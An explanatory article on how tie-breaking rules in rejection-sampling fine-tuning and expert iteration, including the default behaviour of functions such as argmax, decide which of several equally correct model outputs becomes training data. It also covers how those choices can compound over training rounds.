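# Tie-Breaking Rules in Rejection Sampling and Self-Training of Language Models

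## How models are trained on their own selected outputs, and what a tie is

Developers often train a language model on text it wrote itself. They ask it the same question several times, keep the answers that pass a test or score highest, and train the model further on those answers. This is self-training, and its simplest form is rejection sampling. That term comes from statistics. When a distribution is too hard to sample from directly, statisticians sample from an easier one and discard the samples that fail a check. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits the general idea to von Neumann in 1951.

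Several answers often pass the test equally well. If the procedure needs only one of them, whatever it uses to choose between them is a tie-breaking rule. Some papers state their rule. In other cases, the rule is the behaviour of a sorting function that its users never looked up. Either way, the rule determines which of the equally good answers the model learns to imitate in every round of training.

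### The training loop

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers refine language models after their initial training, divides the procedure into four stages:

1. Choose the prompts, and train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a text.
2. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
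3. Score all the answers and select the best.
4. Fine-tune the model on the selected answers, which means adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to write them.

For mathematics and code, a check of the final result can take the place of the reward model.

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A *candidate* is one of the n outputs sampled for the same prompt. The *main criterion* is the test or score meant to decide which candidates are kept. A *round* is one full cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning.

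Three related methods all begin by sampling candidate outputs and scoring them. *Best-of-n* draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights, though many papers also use the name for the sampling step of a training recipe. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* also trains the model on the selected outputs. *Expert iteration* repeats the whole cycle, sampling each time from the newly trained model. Among the best-known recipes, STaR, RAFT and ReST-EM iterate, while the method that first went by the initials RFT is a single pass (*Concise-9B*, 2026). The same paper notes that expert iteration began with tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves, as the expert.

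The model trained on the selected outputs need not be the one that generated them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for robots and other physical agents, drew four candidates per query from a policy that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It filtered these down to about a million examples and used them to retrain a clean earlier checkpoint. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works over several rounds, sampling from the latest model but starting each fine-tuning from the original one. A habit that selection favoured still reaches the new model through the training data.

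### Eight solutions, five of them correct

Suppose the prompt asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 47. The policy writes eight solutions, and a program compares each final number with 47. Five match. The recipe calls for one solution per prompt. These are the five, with invented but plausible lengths in tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model writes):

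| Place in the list | Length in tokens | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | 33 + 20 − 6 |
| 3 | 95 | 33 + 20 − 6 |
| 5 | 340 | writes out every number |
| 6 | 120 | 33 + 20 − 6 |
| 8 | 180 | counts seven in each block of fifteen |

The check gives all five the same mark, so it cannot pick among them. The rule "take the first" keeps number 2, "take the shortest" keeps number 3, and "take the longest" keeps number 5.

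A *tie* exists when two or more candidates have exactly the same value on the main criterion. The *tied set* is the group that shares the top value, here all five. The *tie-break* is the rule, written or accidental, that picks from the tied set. The *trait* is the property that the tie-break favours, which can be anything that differs between the candidates, such as place in the list, length, or probability under the model.

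Finer scores make exact ties rarer, but near-ties can still occur. Suppose a reward model gives the five solutions 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.74 and 0.70, and its scores for the same text vary by about 0.05. The top three are in a *near-tie* because their scores differ by less than the scorer's noise, or less than some stated threshold. A program that takes the maximum will always return the solution scored 0.91, even though the scores give no real reason to prefer it to the other two. An acceptance threshold can also turn graded scores back into ties. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* accepts any answer whose reward reaches a set level for the task, so candidates with different rewards enter the same pool.

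Candidates that tie under a criterion may still differ in quality. *SELF-EXPLORE* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a correct number is strong evidence of sound reasoning when there are many possible answers, but that a correct answer is much weaker evidence for true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, where a bad argument can reach the right option. One of the five solutions above could contain two errors that cancel out. The program would still mark it correct, and a tie-break could choose it.

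Published figures from one training run give an idea of how common ties are. In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) trained a model for Indian engineering entrance exams and sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions.

| Correct solutions out of four | Questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 |
| 1 | 9,647 |
| 2 | 9,066 |
| 3 | 12,643 |
| 4 | 67,247 |

Of the 98,603 questions with at least one correct solution, 88,956 (90%) had two or more. A recipe that kept only one solution per question would have had to break a tie in each of those cases. The share depends on how hard the questions are for the model and how many candidates it writes, but ties are the normal case with a right-or-wrong criterion and a competent model.

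### What published recipes do with the correct ones

The simplest option is to keep every correct solution. Rastogi and colleagues did this for questions with one, two or three correct solutions, but sampled only 10% from those with four. One possible reason to keep fewer is that, by their counts, that group supplied about 80% of all correct solutions, so keeping everything would have filled the training set with questions the model could already do. Keeping all five solutions in the example avoids choosing among them, but gives that prompt five times the weight of a prompt with a single correct solution.

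Others keep the correct solutions and remove duplicates. In the original RFT recipe of Yuan and colleagues (2023), as Hwang and colleagues describe it, the developer samples many solutions, discards repeats using simple heuristics and trains on every correct one that remains. In the example, the result would depend on what counts as a repeat. A strict text match keeps all five, whereas a filter that compares equations might merge numbers 2, 3 and 6, and the developer would then need a rule for which of the three to keep. *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2024) instead balances how often solutions are used. No correct solution appears more than four times in the batch made from a problem, and the counts for any two differ by at most one.

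Yin and colleagues sample ten solutions per prompt and, where several are correct, add one of them at random to the training set. They say they keep only one so that the set does not fill up with the few examples the model is good at. That reason does not explain why they choose it at random, although random choice is sensible.

A growing number of recipes break ties by keeping the shortest correct response. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) selects the shortest correct reasoning path for each question, and *Concise-9B* reports that the developers of the Kimi models fine-tuned on the shortest correct response out of eight. The tie-break is central to these recipes because the developers want a model that writes less. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a method for training web-search agents, applies a similar rule to tool calls and tokens combined. It runs each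 query four times, drops queries on which all runs succeed or all fail, and for each remaining query keeps only the successful run with the best combined score.

Published work also uses list order to select responses. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, and when more than two incorrect responses are available, it keeps at most two, in the order the model generated them. The paper describes the correct response only as one sampled for the same input and does not specify how it is chosen when there are several.

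Such gaps are common in this literature. Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning. His own selection formula is standard. It takes the index of the highest reward for each prompt, but doesn't specify which candidate to choose when two share the maximum. In his worked example of five prompts with four completions each, no prompt has a tie for the highest reward. His alternative scheme takes the highest-scoring completions from the whole table, and he selects five. If he had selected six, three completions with a reward of 0.6 would have tied for the last place.

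Nobody appears to have counted how many papers leave the tie-breaking rule unstated. *SlimSearcher* asserts that traditional rejection sampling typically selects a successful attempt at random, which may be true. But *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* says only "select the top response" in its step-by-step account, which is compatible with any tie-breaking rule.

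### Why naming one winner takes a preference or a coin

Voting theory has a short proof that no deterministic rule can always return one candidate without favouring any.

Grossi (2021) defines three properties of voting rules in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. A rule is *anonymous* if the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots. It is *neutral* if renaming the alternatives renames the winner in the same way. It is *resolute* if it always returns exactly one winner.

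Suppose two voters, Ann and Ben, rank two alternatives, a and b. Ann ranks a first, Ben ranks b first, and the rule picks a. If the names of the alternatives are swapped on both ballots, Ann's ballot puts b first and Ben's puts a first, so a neutral rule must now pick b. But these are the original two ballots with the voters swapped, so an anonymous rule must still pick a. The rule therefore cannot be both neutral and anonymous, and the same contradiction follows if it picks b at the start. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) uses this argument to locate the conflict between the two properties in the rules for breaking ties, and *The River Method* (2025) states the general result that every deterministic tiebreaker violates anonymity or neutrality.

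The problem arises only because of ties. Simple majority has all three properties when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters, by a 1952 theorem of May that Grossi reproduces. Allowing more than one winner also removes the problem. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) notes that anonymity and neutrality are then easy to satisfy together. A recipe allows more than one winner when it keeps the entire tied set.

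Candidate solutions have no voters, so applying the result to training requires a version without voters. Feys (2026) provides one in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, where a rule takes standings that contain ties, plus any further information it may use. If swapping two tied players leaves both the standings and the information unchanged, no rule that produces a strict ranking can treat the players alike. (Feys calls this equal treatment anonymity, but it corresponds to neutrality in Grossi's terms because it concerns the things being ranked.) The remaining options are to leave the tie unbroken or to use arbitrary outside data, such as a coin flip, an alphabetical convention or a seeding fixed in advance.

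The main criterion cannot distinguish between two correct solutions, so a deterministic choice has to draw on something else. Unlike perfectly symmetric players, solutions differ in their text, so a rule such as "take the shorter" is not arbitrary in Feys's sense. But it adds a second criterion, based on information that the main one does not use, and two solutions can also have the same length. Chess organisers apply a series of secondary scores, then toss a coin or use alphabetical order if players are still tied. A selection script that goes from correctness to length to place in the list has the same structure.

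A fixed priority order is therefore a preference, even if a colleague or a software library developer wrote it instead of the researcher. Whether it favors a particular kind of solution depends on how the list was ordered. If the list holds independent draws from the policy in the order they were made, each of the five correct solutions was equally likely to come first, so taking the first is equivalent to choosing at random. If an earlier step sorted the list from shortest to longest, taking the first selects the shortest correct solution.

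The proof does not apply to an explicit lottery, because swapping the candidates does not change the odds. Each candidate has the same chance before the draw, though only one ends up in the training set.

### What a tie-break could change

All five solutions are correct, so training on any one of them need not reduce the model's accuracy on the prompt. The choice is more likely to affect how varied the model's outputs are.

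*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Hwang and colleagues observe that models do much better on maths word problems with several attempts than with one. Policies with the same pass@1 can also differ in pass@k. For example, given two problems, one policy might solve each half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but with eight independent attempts per problem, the first policy reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%.

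*Mode collapse* happens when a policy concentrates on one or a few outputs even though others are equally good. In the example, a model that always computed 33 + 20 − 6 and never counted in blocks would have collapsed onto one method. Pass@k on this problem would not reveal the collapse, because every attempt would still be correct. It would show up on a different problem where counting in blocks works and the formula does not.

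A tie-break can hardly cause this if ties are rare, if the tied candidates are alike in everything that matters, or if the choice between them is unrelated to their content. The counts in *Aryabhata* make it unlikely that ties are rare under right-or-wrong criteria, and recipes that keep the shortest solution deliberately choose by content. So the question is when a rule that applies only to ties changes the trained model.

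## Finding the ties and the rule that settles them

How much a tie-breaking rule can change depends first on how often candidates tie. Many developers can't tell how often this happens because their scripts save only the winning candidates.

### Where exact ties come from

Ties become likely when there are many candidates and few scores they can receive. A pass/fail test has only two scores, so the number of ties depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose it writes eight solutions to a prompt, and each independently has the same chance of being correct:

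| Chance that a solution is correct | Prompts with a tie at the top, among those with any correct solution | Average size of the tied set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 97% | 4.0 |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 6.4 |

If expert iteration works, the chance of a correct solution rises with each round. A tie-break that rarely mattered in the first round may then determine almost every training example a few rounds later.

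Scores on a short scale have the same problem in a milder form. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 has only five possible scores, and fewer in practice if nearly all decent answers get a 4 or a 5.

Scores based on a few trials are also coarse. In *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, Atri and Luo (2026) looked for the best step in a chain of reasoning to restart from. They restarted each chain four times from every eligible step and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. This gives only five possible success rates, and their longest chains have eleven eligible steps, so some steps in those chains must tie.

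Small validation sets produce ties between whole systems. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) searched for a better harness, the code around a language model that controls what is stored, retrieved and shown to the model. In its smallest setting, it scored each of 60 candidate harnesses on eight examples. A count of correct answers out of eight can take nine values, so at least seven of the 60 must share a score. When it used the same eight examples throughout the search, 13 to 16 candidates tied for the top score.

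Scores can also bunch together as candidates improve. Over 20 iterations of that search, the number of validation examples with a past success rate above two thirds rose from 34 to 58 out of 130, while the number between one third and two thirds fell from 22 to 13. An example that every candidate solves adds the same amount to every score, so it can't separate the candidates. The search changed only the harness, not the language model's weights, but the arithmetic would be the same for a policy that improves through training.

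### Counting them

The count requires a log of every candidate, including the losers:

1. For each candidate, record the prompt, the request number, the order of arrival, the round, the sampling settings and the unrounded score. Mark the one that the script selected.
2. For each prompt, find the highest score and count the candidates that have it. This is the size of the tied set.
3. Report how many prompts have a tied set of one, two, three and so on, and what share of the selected training examples came from sets larger than one.

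Prompts on which every candidate fails also count as ties under this procedure, so they need a separate line. If the recipe drops them, the tie-break never applies to them.

When a recipe keeps more than one candidate, only ties at the cut-off affect which candidates it keeps. If it keeps two and the scores are 5, 4, 4 and 4, it keeps the candidate that scored 5, and the tie-breaking rule chooses one of the other three.

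Two bookkeeping errors can distort the count. One is recording a crashed test as a wrong answer. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) avoids this by giving every result a status. An answer that the scorer can't read counts as wrong, while a crash of the test environment triggers a retry and then leaves the result blank. The other error comes from rounding. Two averages that should be equal can differ in the sixteenth digit because the program added the numbers in a different order. The program then misses the tie, and the rounding error decides the winner. Treating scores within a tiny tolerance of each other as equal fixes this.

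### When two different scores should count as equal

A near-tie needs a threshold, and the natural way to set one is to score the same candidates several times. Suppose a judge model marks the five correct solutions from 1 to 10, four times each, with these averages:

| Solution | Average of four marks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.25 |
| 8 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 7.75 |
| 3 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 6.50 |

The developer first estimates how much a single mark varies. She takes a few hundred candidates with repeated marks, computes the variance of the marks within each candidate, averages those variances and takes the square root. Say this gives a standard deviation of 0.8. The rest is short:

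- The standard error of an average of four marks is 0.8 / √4 = 0.40.
- The standard error of the difference between two such averages is √2 × 0.40 ≈ 0.57.
- A difference has to exceed about 1.96 × 0.57 ≈ 1.11 to stand out from the noise at the usual 95% level.

Solutions 2, 8, 6 and 3 are all within 1.11 of the top score and form the tied set. Solution 5 is 1.75 below the top score and drops out. With sixteen marks per solution, the threshold would halve to 0.55, and if the averages stayed the same, solution 3 would drop out too. Measuring every gap from the top score is best, because linking close neighbours instead can bring a clearly worse candidate into the tied set through a long chain of small gaps.

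A difference below the threshold is still some evidence of which solution is better. Solution 2 leads solution 6 by 0.5, so if errors are normally distributed and there is no other information, there is about an 81% chance that solution 2 has the higher true mark. A tie-break that picks solution 6 because it is shorter probably sacrifices a little quality. A wider threshold makes the tie-break overrule the main criterion more often.

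The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Atri and Luo found this when they checked five of their combinations of model and benchmark. Steps chosen as best and scored with the same eight continuations beat randomly chosen steps by 14.25 percentage points, but the advantage was only 4.25 points when four continuations were used to choose the steps and four others to score them. Atri and Luo point out that the two procedures differ in more than the reuse of data, but much of the apparent lead was probably luck. A threshold designed for a single pair of candidates is therefore a little too narrow for the top-scoring candidate in a large group. Repeated scoring also can't average away a constant bias, such as a judge's preference for the first answer.

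Pass/fail results can be noisy. Lee had fourteen models answer 294 questions twice, with the same random seed and at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the output. Of the 4,116 results, 221 (5.37%) changed between runs, with 115 going from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Coding accounted for 73 of the changes and mathematics for one, so a single threshold for all tasks would be too narrow for code or too wide for maths. Lee's models wrote new answers in the second run, so the figure includes variation in the answers and any variation in scoring. A developer choosing between fixed texts should rescore those same texts.

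Lee then used the two runs to choose one model for each of 21 combinations of task and language, with fourteen questions in each. In ten combinations, several models tied for the top score, and he chose the cheapest. He also treated a one-question lead as a tie if the leading model cost more and did not keep its lead in both runs. He added this rule because of the results for coding in Hindi, where Claude Fable 5 beat Grok 4.3 by one question in the first run and tied with it in the second. Claude Fable 5 cost $3.45 for the fourteen questions, while Grok 4.3 cost $0.09. Extending the rule to the other combinations lowered the total from 267 correct answers to 262, a loss smaller than the change between runs.

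Lee chose the rule after seeing the results, which he acknowledges is a weakness. He calculated totals under three versions of it, and they ranged from 261 to 267. Someone selecting training data could also choose a threshold after seeing the results, so they should set it before looking at which candidates it favours.

### What the software does when nobody chose a rule

Most selection scripts find the largest value with a standard function, which has its own rule for ties. According to the documentation of NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, `argmax` returns the position of the first maximum. PyTorch's *torch.argmax* describes the same rule for that library, which many developers use to train models. Data APIs' *argmax*, part of a shared standard for such libraries, also specifies the first occurrence.

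The guarantee no longer applies when a developer wants the best four candidates instead of the best one. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.topk*, the positions of tied elements may vary from one call to the next. Developers can't assume this variation is random choice, because the documentation doesn't guarantee each tied candidate an equal chance.

Plain Python is more predictable. Peters (2006), in *min() & max() vs sorted()*, explained that `max` scans from left to right and returns the first of any items tied for largest. Python's *Document 'stability' of builtin min() and max()* records a later proposal to document this as a guarantee. Python's sort is also *stable*, so items with equal scores stay in their original order. A script that sorts from lowest to highest and takes the last item will therefore pick the last tied candidate, even though it looks equivalent to calling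 `max`.

Python's `Counter.most_common`, a convenient function for majority votes, lists answers with equal counts in the order they first appeared. The documentation described that order as arbitrary until *bpo-36057 Update docs and tests for ordering in collections.Counter* changed the text in 2019. The order matters for recipes that have no answer key and treat the most common answer as correct, because it determines which solutions count as correct when the vote is tied. Atri and Luo state that they break ties by taking the answer that appeared earliest.

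The effect is easy to see on the running example, where solutions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 pass:

| What the script does | Solution it keeps |
|---|---|
| NumPy or PyTorch `argmax` on the scores | 2 |
| Python `max`, comparing scores only | 2 |
| Stable sort from high to low with `reverse=True`, take the first | 2 |
| Stable sort from low to high, take the last | 8 |
| Loop that replaces the best so far if the new score is higher | 2 |
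| Loop that replaces the best so far if the new score is higher or equal | 8 |
| PyTorch `topk` with k = 1 | any of the five |
| Python `max` on pairs of score and length | 5 |

Solution 2 uses the formula and solution 8 counts in blocks, so replacing `>` with `>=` changes which method the model learns from this prompt. The rule in the last row is especially easy to introduce by mistake. When two pairs have equal first elements, Python compares their second elements. A developer who stores (score, length) pairs and calls `max` on them therefore unintentionally keeps the longest of the tied solutions. If the second element is the solution's text, `max` picks the text that comes last in alphabetical order.

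An upgrade or a change of hardware can change how `argmax` breaks ties, even if the developer's own code stays the same. In a forum thread titled *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 reported getting the last position from a list of four equal values. Someone who replied recalled that the developers had fixed this only in 1.7. According to the documentation of MindSpore, another machine-learning library, its `argmax` may not return the first occurrence on Ascend processors.

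The simplest check is to give the real selection function a list of equal scores, on the machine that will run it, and see which position it returns. For an old run, the log can give a good indication of the rule. If the script picked the earliest member of every tied set, the rule was almost certainly "take the first", since a fair draw would pick the earliest member of any given set of five only one time in five.

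### When "first" stands for something else

Picking the first tied sample is as good as picking one at random if the samples are drawn independently and listed in the order the script requested them, but ordinary engineering choices can break that condition.

A script may begin the list with a greedy output, which the model writes by taking its most probable token at every step, and follow it with seven random samples. Suppose the greedy output is correct on 70% of prompts. A rule that takes the first correct output then trains the model on its greedy output for all of those prompts. If the greedy output were one of five tied outputs, a random draw would select it 20% of the time. The script's author may have put the greedy output first to make the log easier to read, but the rule then favors outputs with high probability under the model.

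A pipeline can also pool candidates over several rounds, with the oldest listed first. Once a prompt has a correct solution from round one, "take the first" returns that solution in every later round, so new solutions enter the training data only for prompts that the earlier models failed. If the newest round is listed first, the example comes from the latest policy whenever that policy has a correct solution.

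A less visible case is *asynchronous generation*, in which a server works on many requests at once and returns each output when it is finished. If all eight solutions start together and are generated at the same speed, they finish in order of length, so a script that appends each one as it arrives sorts the list from shortest to longest. In the running example, "take the first" would then keep solution 3, which has 95 tokens, while the five correct solutions average 189. This is a deduction from how parallel generation works, and the effect would be weaker if requests wait in a queue or run at different speeds. The script can avoid this ordering by storing each output under its request number.

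Shuffling the candidates before selection removes all three problems. It takes one line of code, and saving the random seed makes the choice reproducible.

### A selector that learned the wrong position

Atri and Luo show how much an index rule can harm a model that learns from its choices. They trained a selector to predict the best step of a reasoning chain to restart from, without seeing how the restarts turned out. In each chain, they gave a positive label to the step whose four continuations succeeded most often and negative labels to the rest. (Chains with eleven eligible steps had two positives.) Several steps often tied for the last positive label, and in the first version of the labels, they gave it to the earliest.

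The score they report places the selector on a scale. Zero means that its chosen steps do as well as steps picked uniformly at random, and one means that they do as well as the best steps in hindsight. They ran the comparison with five random seeds:

| Training loss | Ties to the earliest step | Ties at random |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (binary cross-entropy) | −0.175 | +0.095 |
| Listwise (ListNet) | +0.123 | +0.123 |

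The pointwise selector did worse than random choice under the earliest-step rule but better when ties were broken randomly. Its difference from random choice changed sign in all five seeds, ranging from −0.218 to −0.137 under the earliest-step rule and from +0.050 to +0.134 with random tie-breaking.

The tie-breaking rule was so harmful because the labels trained the selector to pick early steps, whereas late steps tend to be good places to restart. In the same paper, a fixed rule that always restarts from the last eligible steps did about as well as the full learned system.

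The two losses handle tied steps differently. Binary cross-entropy treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question. If a chain has four steps with success rates of 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.25, the earliest-step rule labels them 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the selector has to score the second step high and the third low, although they did equally well. Over thousands of chains, the selector learns to favor the earlier of the tied steps, because their order best predicts the label. Random tie-breaking still labels one step positive and the other negative, but each is positive half the time, so their order no longer predicts the label.

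ListNet compares the steps of a chain with each other and doesn't need positive and negative labels. In its standard form, it turns the success rates into targets that add up to one, with higher rates getting larger targets. For the same four steps, the targets are about 0.20, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.15. Equal success rates get equal targets, so ListNet doesn't need a tie-breaking rule.

So the problem comes more from converting success rates to labels than from the choice between a pointwise and a listwise loss. A pointwise loss trained on the success rates themselves would also avoid it, while a listwise loss trained on a single hard winner would not. The rest of Atri and Luo's results fit this reading. Once ties were broken at random, ListNet led by only 0.013 in a larger comparison with 24 seeds, with an interval that includes zero. After seeing those results, they extended the comparison to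 64 seeds and found a small advantage of 0.018.

This is direct evidence that a tie-break can change a trained model. But the selector scores steps rather than writing text, and it was trained on fixed labels without repeated rounds.

### A search with many ties and an unchanged ranking

The harness search in *Task-CoEvolve* looks like a counterexample. Miyai and colleagues compared three ways of evaluating candidates on a small budget. "Naive" uses the same few examples throughout, "Random-Resample" draws new ones at each iteration, and their own method favours examples on which earlier candidates disagreed. Each search ends by picking the candidate with the highest score. By default, they gave ties to the earliest candidate, and they then checked what would happen if the latest won. The table gives accuracy on separate test data, averaged over three runs:

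| Share of validation examples | Method | Candidates sharing the top score | Earliest wins | Latest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Naive | 13–16 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| 7% | Random-Resample | 2–5 | 47.0 | 45.6 |
| 7% | Task-CoEvolve | 1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 20% | Naive | 4–12 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| 20% | Random-Resample | 1–2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| 20% | Task-CoEvolve | 1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |

The methods rank in the same order under both rules, but the gaps between them are less stable. At the 7% budget, Task-CoEvolve leads Naive by 2.4 points if the earliest candidate wins and by 5.8 if the latest does. Miyai and colleagues chose the rule that is more favorable to the competing methods. Three runs are too few to be sure of the change in the gap, since Naive's results under the earliest rule had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, but readers who care about the size of the improvement should still check which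 rule was used.

Their own method weights each example by how likely it was to be drawn, which puts scores on a nearly continuous scale. This removes exact ties without adding much information. When they rescored all 60 candidates from one search on the full validation set, the rank correlation between the estimated and full scores was 0.13 at the 7% budget, and the candidate that had won the search ranked tenth. The exact ties had become near-ties, and noise was deciding them.

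The two experiments differ mainly in what happens after the tie-break. Miyai and colleagues used it once per search to choose a finished harness, and did not train a model on that choice. Atri and Luo used it to label many chains, always in the same direction, and then trained a model that could learn the pattern. Their rule favoured early steps, which mattered directly to their result because early steps are poor places to restart. Whether a harness comes early or late in a search seems to have a weaker and less certain connection with its quality.

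Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is closer to the step selector, since the tie-break chooses training examples for thousands of prompts and the policy learns from them. The effect may be weaker, though, because the pointwise selector was trained on the losing steps as explicit negatives, whereas the policy isn't trained on the losing solutions at all. Fine-tuning makes the winning solution more likely, and the losing ones become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

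## Calculating how strongly a tie-break selects over repeated rounds

Fine-tuning on a winning output makes similar outputs more common, so the next round's tied sets contain more of them for the same rule to pick. The percentages below show how quickly this can happen. They are calculated, except where a named experiment measured them.

### From 10% to 99.9% in three rounds

Take a trait that an output either has or lacks, such as counting in blocks instead of using the formula. Let q be the share of tied outputs that have it, and let k be the number of outputs that tie on each prompt. A tie-break that favours the trait keeps an output with it whenever the tied set contains one. That fails only when all k outputs lack the trait, which happens with probability (1 − q)^k. The share of selected outputs with the trait is therefore:

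1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 10% and k = 4, this is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%.

Now suppose the model imitates its training data perfectly, so that 34% of its new tied outputs have the trait. The share without it is 0.9^4, and the second round raises that to the fourth power again, giving 0.9^16. After T rounds, the share without the trait is:

(1 − q)^(k^T)

In the example, the share with the trait goes from 10% to 34%, 81% and 99.9%.

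A rare trait spreads slowly at first. While q is small, each round multiplies it by about k. With k = 4, a trait found in one tied output in a thousand reaches 0.4% after one round and 1.6% after two, so a developer who checked then would see almost no sign of it. The next four rounds take it to 6%, 23%, 64% and 98%.

### The same result for best-of-n and for tournaments

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training a model to produce its own best-of-N outputs directly. It states the general rule for language models that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N policy is the same as best-of-N² sampling from the original policy. For example, the best of four outputs, each already the best of four, is the best of sixteen. M rounds give best-of-N^M. If "better" means "has the trait", three rounds with four tied outputs select for the trait as strongly as one round with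 64.

Goldberg and Deb derived this rule more than thirty years earlier, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, for programs that evolve solutions by copying the winners of small tournaments. An individual from a low-scoring group is copied only if all s entrants in a tournament come from that group, so the group's share Q becomes Q^s. Their equation closely matched a simulation with tournaments of three. They also estimated that the best individual, starting as one of n, takes about (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s generations to fill the population. For a trait that starts at one in a thousand, this gives 6.4 rounds with four tied outputs and 12.8 with two.

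Sessa and colleagues assume that the reward ranks all outputs strictly, and a footnote adds that any arbitrary strict ordering can break ties. Their theorem holds for any such ordering, but repeated selection amplifies the arbitrary ordering as much as it amplifies the reward. With a pass/fail criterion and a competent model, most of the selection is among tied outputs, where the reward has no effect.

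Their experiments also show that repeated selection keeps working in real training. They trained a summarisation model to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 outputs from a reference copy of itself, which they updated every 1,000 steps. Its reward kept rising, while the reward of models that imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 outputs from a fixed starting policy levelled off, soonest for the smallest N. This is evidence about selection on a main criterion rather than a tie-break, since they didn't track any trait among tied outputs. When they used only the part of their loss equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners, the model climbed less far up the reward ranking, so assuming full imitation is optimistic for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

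### How much of the selection the model learns

The *transfer rate* is the share of the difference between selected and average outputs that the model shows after one round of training. If 10% of tied outputs had the trait, 34% of the selected ones did, and 22% of the new model's tied outputs do, the transfer rate is (22 − 10) / (34 − 10), or one half. Writing h for the rate, the new share is:

q + h × [1 − (1 − q)^k − q]

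With h at one half, the trait goes from 10% to 22%, 43% and 66% in three rounds. The difference from full imitation is greatest at the end of the process. The last outputs without the trait disappear almost at once under full imitation, whereas their share roughly halves each round at a rate of one half.

The definition comes from the breeder's equation of quantitative genetics. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, writes it as R = h²S, where h² is the heritability of the trait. The selection differential S is the mean of the selected parents minus the mean of their whole generation. The response R is the mean of the offspring minus that same generation mean. If the average ear of corn has 100 kernels, the breeder selects parents averaging 120, and heritability is 0.5, the next generation should average 110. The definition used here replaces h²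 with the transfer rate.

The same definition works for a trait measured on a scale, such as length. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution from 16 samples shortened outputs by only 12% on average. If the selected solutions had been 30% shorter than average, for example, the transfer rate would have been 0.4. An iterative method in the same experiments shortened outputs by a similar amount, so several rounds may not always beat one, although the methods differed in more than the number of rounds.

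The analogy with breeding has several limits. A breeder can estimate heritability before selecting anything, by comparing relatives, but a developer has to train the model to measure the transfer rate. In the first round, the equation therefore only defines that rate and can't predict the result. Later rounds are hard to predict even for breeders. According to Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, the equation strictly predicts only the first generation, because selection changes gene frequencies and with them the genetic variance. Geneticists predict further ahead by assuming infinitely many genes with tiny effects, an assumption that Hill calls biologically unrealistic but that often works. There is no established equivalent for neural network weights.

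Fine-tuning can also pass on the effects of luck. If a solution came out short because the sampler happened to pick a brief phrase, fine-tuning on it still makes that short text more likely. In cattle breeding, by contrast, a cow that gives more milk because of better pasture doesn't pass that advantage on to her calves.

The rate also depends on the developer's settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It can fall outside the range from zero to one. For example, if the developer lowers the sampling temperature after training, common outputs become more common and rare ones rarer. A trait that already had a majority could then exceed its share of the training data, while a minority trait could become less common despite winning every tie.

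Finally, calves inherit from their own parents, but all prompts share one set of weights. Training on the shortest solutions to arithmetic problems may shorten answers to history questions, including questions on which only one candidate passed and the tie-break never applied. A transfer rate measured on the training prompts may therefore differ from the rate on other prompts. (A later section covers how to estimate it from logs.)

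Correlated traits cause problems in both fields. *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of body mass in wild birds, warns that the breeder's equation must include every genetically correlated trait that causally affects fitness. In the running example, the two shortest solutions both use the formula, so a rule that picks short solutions would also change which method the model uses. Someone who tracked only length would miss that change.

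### What can slow the trait or stop it

The formulas assume that k stays fixed, that the model can learn the trait, and that nothing pushes back.

A model can't learn some traits from the selected solutions. For example, the text of a solution doesn't show its position in a list of independent samples, so position has a transfer rate of zero, and "take the first" has no effect even after a hundred rounds.

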